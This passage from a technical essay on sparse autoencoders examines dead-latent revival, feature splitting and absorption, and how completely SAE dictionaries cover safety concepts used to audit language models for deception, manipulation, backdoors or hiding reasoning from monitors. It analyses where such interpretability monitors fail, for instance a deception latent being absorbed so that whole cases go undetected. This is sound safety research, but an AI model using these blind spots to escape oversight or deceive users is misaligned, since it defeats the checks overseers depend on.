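Even a revived latent with a clear meaning may add nothing new to the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for ordinary text encoded in base64. These three latents subdivide a concept that the smaller dictionary already covered.

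Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a method called stitching to separate such splits from new information. It compares a small SAE with a larger one trained on the same activations:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar atom in the smaller one.
2. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2), call the latent "novel" and add it to the smaller SAE.
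3. Otherwise, treat it as a new version of something the smaller SAE already represents. Adding it would count the same information twice, so swap it for the similar latents.

The GPT-2 experiment moved in four steps from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. Adding the novel latents lowered the error on average, so the smaller SAEs had been missing information. Swapping in the other latents also lowered the error on average and reduced the number of active latents. Larger dictionaries therefore add new information and also use more latents for what smaller ones already cover. The experiment compares dictionaries of different sizes, so it is only indirect evidence about revival, but a revived latent adds capacity in much the same way.

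Larger SAEs also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours the larger set. For ten colours and ten shapes, the two dictionaries would have 20 and 100 latents. The larger one can have five times as many live latents and still represent the same 20 concepts.

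The group looked for such blends by training a second SAE on the atoms of the first. This second SAE broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether the Einstein latent is redundant depends on the purpose. It may be what someone studying facts about Einstein needs, but it is not a basic unit that the dictionary had lacked.

AuxK can create a blend even when no concept is missing. Suppose the encoder directions equal the three atoms at 120° from before, and d₁ and d₂ sometimes occur together. For y = d₁ + d₂, the encoder returns only half of each coefficient, so the residual is ½(d₁ + d₂). A dead latent trained on this residual learns the direction d₁ + d₂. If its bias settles at −½, its activation is ½ when both atoms are active and zero when only one is. The SAE then reconstructs all these inputs perfectly, but the fourth latent only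 corrects the encoder's error.

Stitching would misclassify this latent. Its atom has a cosine of only ½ with d₁ and d₂, so it would count as novel, and adding it would lower the error. A drop in error shows that the smaller SAE failed to reconstruct something, either because it lacked a concept or because its encoder was weak.

A revived latent may also copy another latent, and copies can be hard to tell from splits. Bouzid and colleagues noticed seven apparent repetitions among the 61 best-described latents in the X-ray SAE. The rare hemidiaphragm latent was one of them because a second latent had the same description. The two might be duplicates, or they might respond to different ways of reporting the same finding, a difference that a short description would miss.

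Splits can also make a dictionary less useful. Bouchacourt and Brison matched medical questions to documents by comparing their sparse codes. With up to 256 active latents, the smallest dictionary matched or outperformed the larger ones on all six datasets. Splitting is one possible explanation. If a general latent splits in two, a question may activate one half and the relevant document the other, so their codes no longer overlap on that concept.

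## Completeness for features that matter to safety

A safety auditor depends on individual latents even more than a search tool does. Suppose an auditor wants to use an SAE to check whether a language model deceives its users. The check works only if four things are true:

1. The model represents the concept in the activations that the SAE reads.
2. The dictionary has a live latent for it.
3. The latent fires whenever the concept is present.
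4. The auditor can find the latent among thousands or millions of others and understand what it stands for.

Completeness is the share of the model's concepts in some domain that have a working latent, so it depends on whether each concept has a live latent and how reliably that latent fires. Reviving dead latents directly affects the first and can raise or lower the second. Each extra live latent also makes an auditor's search longer. Revival can't change what the model represents, because it doesn't modify the model.

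The share of cases a check catches is the product of the success rates at each step. If 60% of concepts have a latent, a latent fires in 90% of the cases where it should, and the auditor finds 80% of the relevant latents, the check catches 43% of cases. If revival raised the share of concepts with a latent to 80% and changed nothing else, the check would catch 58%.

### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

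In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model. The largest had 34 million latents, of which 12 million were live. They counted a latent as dead if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
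| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest SAE had a dictionary 32 times as large as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live latents. Some of the additional latents divided old concepts more finely. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, almost exactly in proportion to the number of live latents. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

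Templeton and colleagues found SAE latents related to deception, power-seeking, flattery and backdoors in code. They warned against reading too much into this, because a model can represent deception without being deceptive. An auditor mostly wants a latent that fires when the model itself is deceiving someone, and a latent that fires on deception in crime novels may not do that.

To measure completeness, the group gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether the concept was central to that description. The model could list every London borough, but the group found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE.

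That figure is rough. Close to 300 latents could be active on a token, so a borough's latent might rank sixth and go uncounted. The test was also lenient in some cases. It would just barely accept a latent for mid-20th-century physicists as a Feynman latent if the description singled him out. A concept without its own latent can also be represented by several latents together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but this is little help to an auditor who doesn't know which combination to watch.

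### How large a dictionary a rare concept needs

Templeton and colleagues then looked at which concepts had latents, using 100 to 200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They counted how often each name appeared in a sample of text similar to the SAEs' training data. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its name appeared with a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or roughly once in 12 million tokens for the largest SAE.

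The table uses this relation to estimate how many latents a dictionary needs in total for a 50% chance of representing a rare safety concept. It gives estimates for no dead latents, for 65% dead, and for a death rate that keeps rising with dictionary size. The last column assumes that the number of live latents grows as the total to the power 0.7, as it did between each of the three SAEs and the next.

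| Concept occurs once in | None dead | 65% dead | Rising death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 10 million | 29 million | 27 million |
| 100 million tokens | 100 million | 290 million | 710 million |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | 2.9 billion | 19 billion |

Dead latents substantially reduce coverage at the bottom of this table, but reviving them would have a limited effect. If every latent in the largest SAE were alive, the 50% point would move from once in 12 million tokens to once in 34 million. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would most likely still have no latent. In general, if a share d of the latents is dead, reviving all of them extends coverage to concepts that are rarer by a factor of at most 1/(1 − d). This factor is 2.9 for the Claude SAE and only 1.08 for the GPT-4 SAE of Gao and colleagues, in which 7% of latents were dead. Covering even rarer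 concepts requires a larger dictionary or different training data.

Even these gains hold only if a revived latent learns a new concept as easily as one that never died. The evidence comes from three SAEs of different sizes, with no comparison of revival methods. The count of live latents is also uncertain, because some latents counted as dead may have correctly represented rare concepts.

Safety concepts are hard to place on this scale. Deception is a common subject in text, so even a small dictionary should have a latent for it, but an obscure toxin may appear extremely rarely. A behaviour such as a model hiding its reasoning from a monitor has no single word whose frequency can be counted, and nobody has tested whether the relation holds for such concepts.

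### Latents that stay silent when they should fire

A live latent can still miss some cases of its feature if another latent fires in its place, as when a "labrador" latent keeps the "dog" latent from firing. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and measured it with a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word.

One latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B fires on words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its atom has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S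 as the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the atom, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure probably understates the problem because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

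Absorption can occur even when no latents are dead and the dictionary is the right size. In a simulation with four perpendicular features and four latents, the SAE recovered every feature when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared, although all four latents were alive.

*SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. For a safety monitor, it matters whether such misses are random. If a deception latent misses each deceptive token independently with a probability of 5%, it would miss every token of a ten-token lie about once in ten trillion cases. But if a latent for forged invoices has absorbed deception, and so fires in place of the deception latent, the monitor can miss every forged invoice, however long. An average score over many kinds of deception would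 barely fall as a result.

Revival could widen such gaps, because each new latent for a specific case can stop a general latent from firing on that case. Wider SAEs show more absorption, which is consistent with this but is only indirect evidence.

An auditor can find absorbing latents by comparing every atom with a direction learned from labelled examples. The "short" latent's cosine of 0.12 stands out because the best match among 16,384 random atoms in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would be only about 0.08. But the auditor must already suspect the concept and have examples of it.

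### What the reconstruction leaves out

A concept may also sit in the part of the activations that no latent rebuilds. The three Claude SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to a third unaccounted for. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with one layer's activations replaced by their SAE's reconstruction, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. With so few dead latents in that SAE, revival could have repaired little of this. (A more common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero, gave the same SAE a score of 98.2%.)

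Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the residuals of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted the best linear map from the activation y to the residual e, and called its prediction the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. If the dictionary lacks an atom d, the residual contains the part of y along d. A linear map can copy that part as long as other concepts don't interfere too much, so missing concepts should show up mainly in the linear error.

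The map explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance. As SAEs grew while the number of active latents stayed fixed, the linear error shrank, but the nonlinear error stayed about constant in the middle layers. Engels and colleagues concluded that the nonlinear error probably contains fewer concepts that a larger SAE could learn.

They tested this by training new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error, and its latents were about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences are small, and an SAE that explains 41% of the nonlinear error has found some structure in it. The result therefore supports the claim that the nonlinear error contains fewer concepts, but not that it contains none. Both parts also damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

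Replacing the encoder with a better one, a pursuit algorithm, while keeping the same dictionaries reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

For rare concepts, this way of splitting the residual is nearly uninformative. Suppose a concept has strength 1 when present and occurs with probability p, and that other concepts add variance s² along its direction. The best linear readout along that direction explains a fraction p/(p + s²) of the concept's variance. For a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens, with s² = 0.05, the fraction is 0.00002%. A missing concept this rare would fall almost entirely into the nonlinear error. It would also almost certainly be absent from the 247,000 activations in the experiment.

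The split between the linear and nonlinear parts of the residual matters for revival because AuxK trains dead latents on both. In one Gemma SAE with about 16,000 latents, the two parts were about equally large. If the nonlinear part does contain few learnable concepts, much of the residual would be the wrong target for training dead latents.

An auditor can at least use the residual to see where the SAE is weak. A linear probe could usually predict 70% to 95% of the variation in the residual's squared length, and larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. When the SAE reconstructs a token badly, an inactive latent is weaker evidence that its feature is absent.

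### Training on selected data

If a concept's frequency determines whether it gets a latent, training on text where the concept is common could remove the need for a very large dictionary. Suppose a concept occurs once in 100 million tokens, and selecting the text makes it a thousand times as common. The dictionary would then need about 100,000 live latents instead of 100 million, according to the relation for the Claude SAEs.

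In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried this by fine-tuning general SAEs. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar web text, then fine-tuned an SAE for Gemma-2B on that text. To see which words the latents covered, they listed the ten output tokens each latent promotes most strongly. Rare physics terms appeared in these lists much more often than in the lists for an SAE fine-tuned on general web text.

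Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in Claude's mattered, because the two datasets closely resembled each other. Muhamed and colleagues changed only the SAE's data, and their results suggest that frequency in that data matters in its own right.

Their best-known result is less relevant to rare concepts. They took a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They then removed the latents responsible and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. It rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with general SAEs and to 88.5% with specialised ones. When they also retrained the classifier, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, respectively. However, gender is a common concept in biographies, and they chose the latents using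 balanced labels, which an auditor may not have.

They also changed the training loss to give more weight to badly reconstructed inputs. With a loss L for each of N inputs, it minimises

(1/t) log((1/N) Σ exp(tL)).

This is close to the ordinary average when t is near zero and approaches the largest loss in the batch as t grows. The change increased coverage of rare physics terms and made the latents' descriptions more accurate, but it also favoured broader latents, which give less precise control. It resembles K-SVD's rule of copying the worst-represented data point, so noisy inputs could distort its results in the same way.

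Both versions depend on good seed examples. Like feature anchoring, they can help an auditor who already knows what to look for, but are much less likely to reveal a danger nobody has thought of.

### SAEs against simple probes

An auditor with labelled examples may not need an SAE. They could instead train a linear probe, which learns one direction that separates positive from negative examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two methods detect harmful intent, meaning that a user asks for help with something harmful.

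The training set had 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals, and harmless requests that looked dangerous. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored above 0.99 on the test prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse on the test prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

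The latents didn't capture some of the information. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored almost the same as one trained on the raw activations, but on new prompts it scored 0.048 lower. So for this concept, the unexplained part of the activations contains information that matters to safety.

Smith and colleagues suggested that the dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, that it may have learned them badly, or that harmful intent may be a blend of many concepts with no simple description. Revival could help only with missing directions. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and negative results from other groups, including Apollo Research's work on detecting deception. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also reports that SAE-based probes do not consistently beat simpler methods in difficult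 conditions, and that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to practical usefulness.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues replied that such failures are due to badly learned dictionaries rather than to sparse coding itself. They also argued that linear probes are limited. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a sparse solver needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096 dimensions, too few for a linear readout, so a probe that is perfect on familiar data could fail on new combinations of concepts.

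The argument is sound within its scope, but the limit applies to recovering all the concepts, and an auditor may need only one. The harmful-intent probe, which targets one concept, handled new jailbreaks almost perfectly. The reply also gives little reason for confidence in current SAEs, since the group's own classical dictionaries failed with 10,000 concepts.

A stronger argument for SAEs is that they can reveal patterns nobody has labelled. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They fixed the data before training, which helped the linear probe too, and thought simpler methods might also have found the flaw. They also pointed to an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which SAE latents had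 a slight advantage because the study used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt.

### SAE features in the audits of 2026

Anthropic has continued to use SAEs for this kind of exploration. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described experiments with SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour, alongside other interpretability methods. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on the model's internal representations and on monitoring activations during training.

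According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a reader's summary of the Mythos card, the SAE read activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradients to pick out the features that most affected the model's behaviour, which had names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, another summary by the same reader, reports that Anthropic flagged transcripts with unusually high feature activations, then grouped and filtered them.

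Such a search can uncover bad behaviour, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that there is none. If an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the model manipulates users in some particular way, and the check that catches 43% of cases finds nothing, the suspicion falls only to about 6%, assuming the check never raises false alarms. With latents for 80% of concepts instead of 60%, it falls to 4.5%. Reading more transcripts wouldn't help much if the dictionary has no latent for the behaviour, because the missing latent would affect the check on every transcript.

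Feature names can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. Most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also found that weak activations were less specific. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present, which an auditor needs to know before treating an inactive latent as evidence that the concept is absent.

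Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of tools like SAEs "don't speak for themselves" and presents a method that turns activations into text. The text has no dead latents and is easier to read than SAE outputs, but it can still leave out a concept, so completeness remains a problem.

### Testing revival on safety concepts

Smith and colleagues ran something close to a direct test of revival. Before fine-tuning their SAEs on chat data, they re-initialised a varying share of the latents at random, because they suspected that the existing latents were "already taken" and couldn't adapt to new concepts. The share re-initialised made no statistically significant difference to the detection of harmful intent, and re-initialising latents slightly lowered interpretability scores.

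This is weak evidence about revival, because the procedure overwrote latents whether or not they were dead. The fine-tuning was also short, the results were noisy, and harmful intent is a broad concept that may not correspond to one latent even in a good dictionary.

A better experiment would train SAEs of the same size on the same data and change only the treatment of dead latents (none, resampling, AuxK or a centred start). A linear probe could first confirm that the model represents each of a few hundred narrow safety concepts. The experiment would then count how many of these concepts have a working latent in each SAE. A latent should count as working if it fires on nearly every occurrence of the concept, including each known subtype, without too many false alarms in ordinary text. Auditors who don't know which SAE they have could then try to find the latents.

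The result of the test would depend largely on which concepts are chosen. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B with 65,536 latents, of which 61% were dead. If the relation for the Claude SAEs holds there, full revival would lower the frequency at which half of concepts have a latent from about once in 26,000 tokens to once in 66,000. Revival would not change coverage of much more common concepts, which would already have latents, or of much rarer ones, which would still lack them. The test therefore needs concepts in or near this range, which are common enough that examples are easy to collect. With 200 such concepts, an increase in coverage from 50% to 60% would be about two standard errors.

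Each method would need several training runs, because SAEs that differ only in random seed can share less than half their latents. It would also help to train a larger SAE without revival, sized to end up with as many live latents as the SAE trained with revival. If the larger SAE covered more of the concepts, revived latents would be less useful for coverage than latents that had never died.
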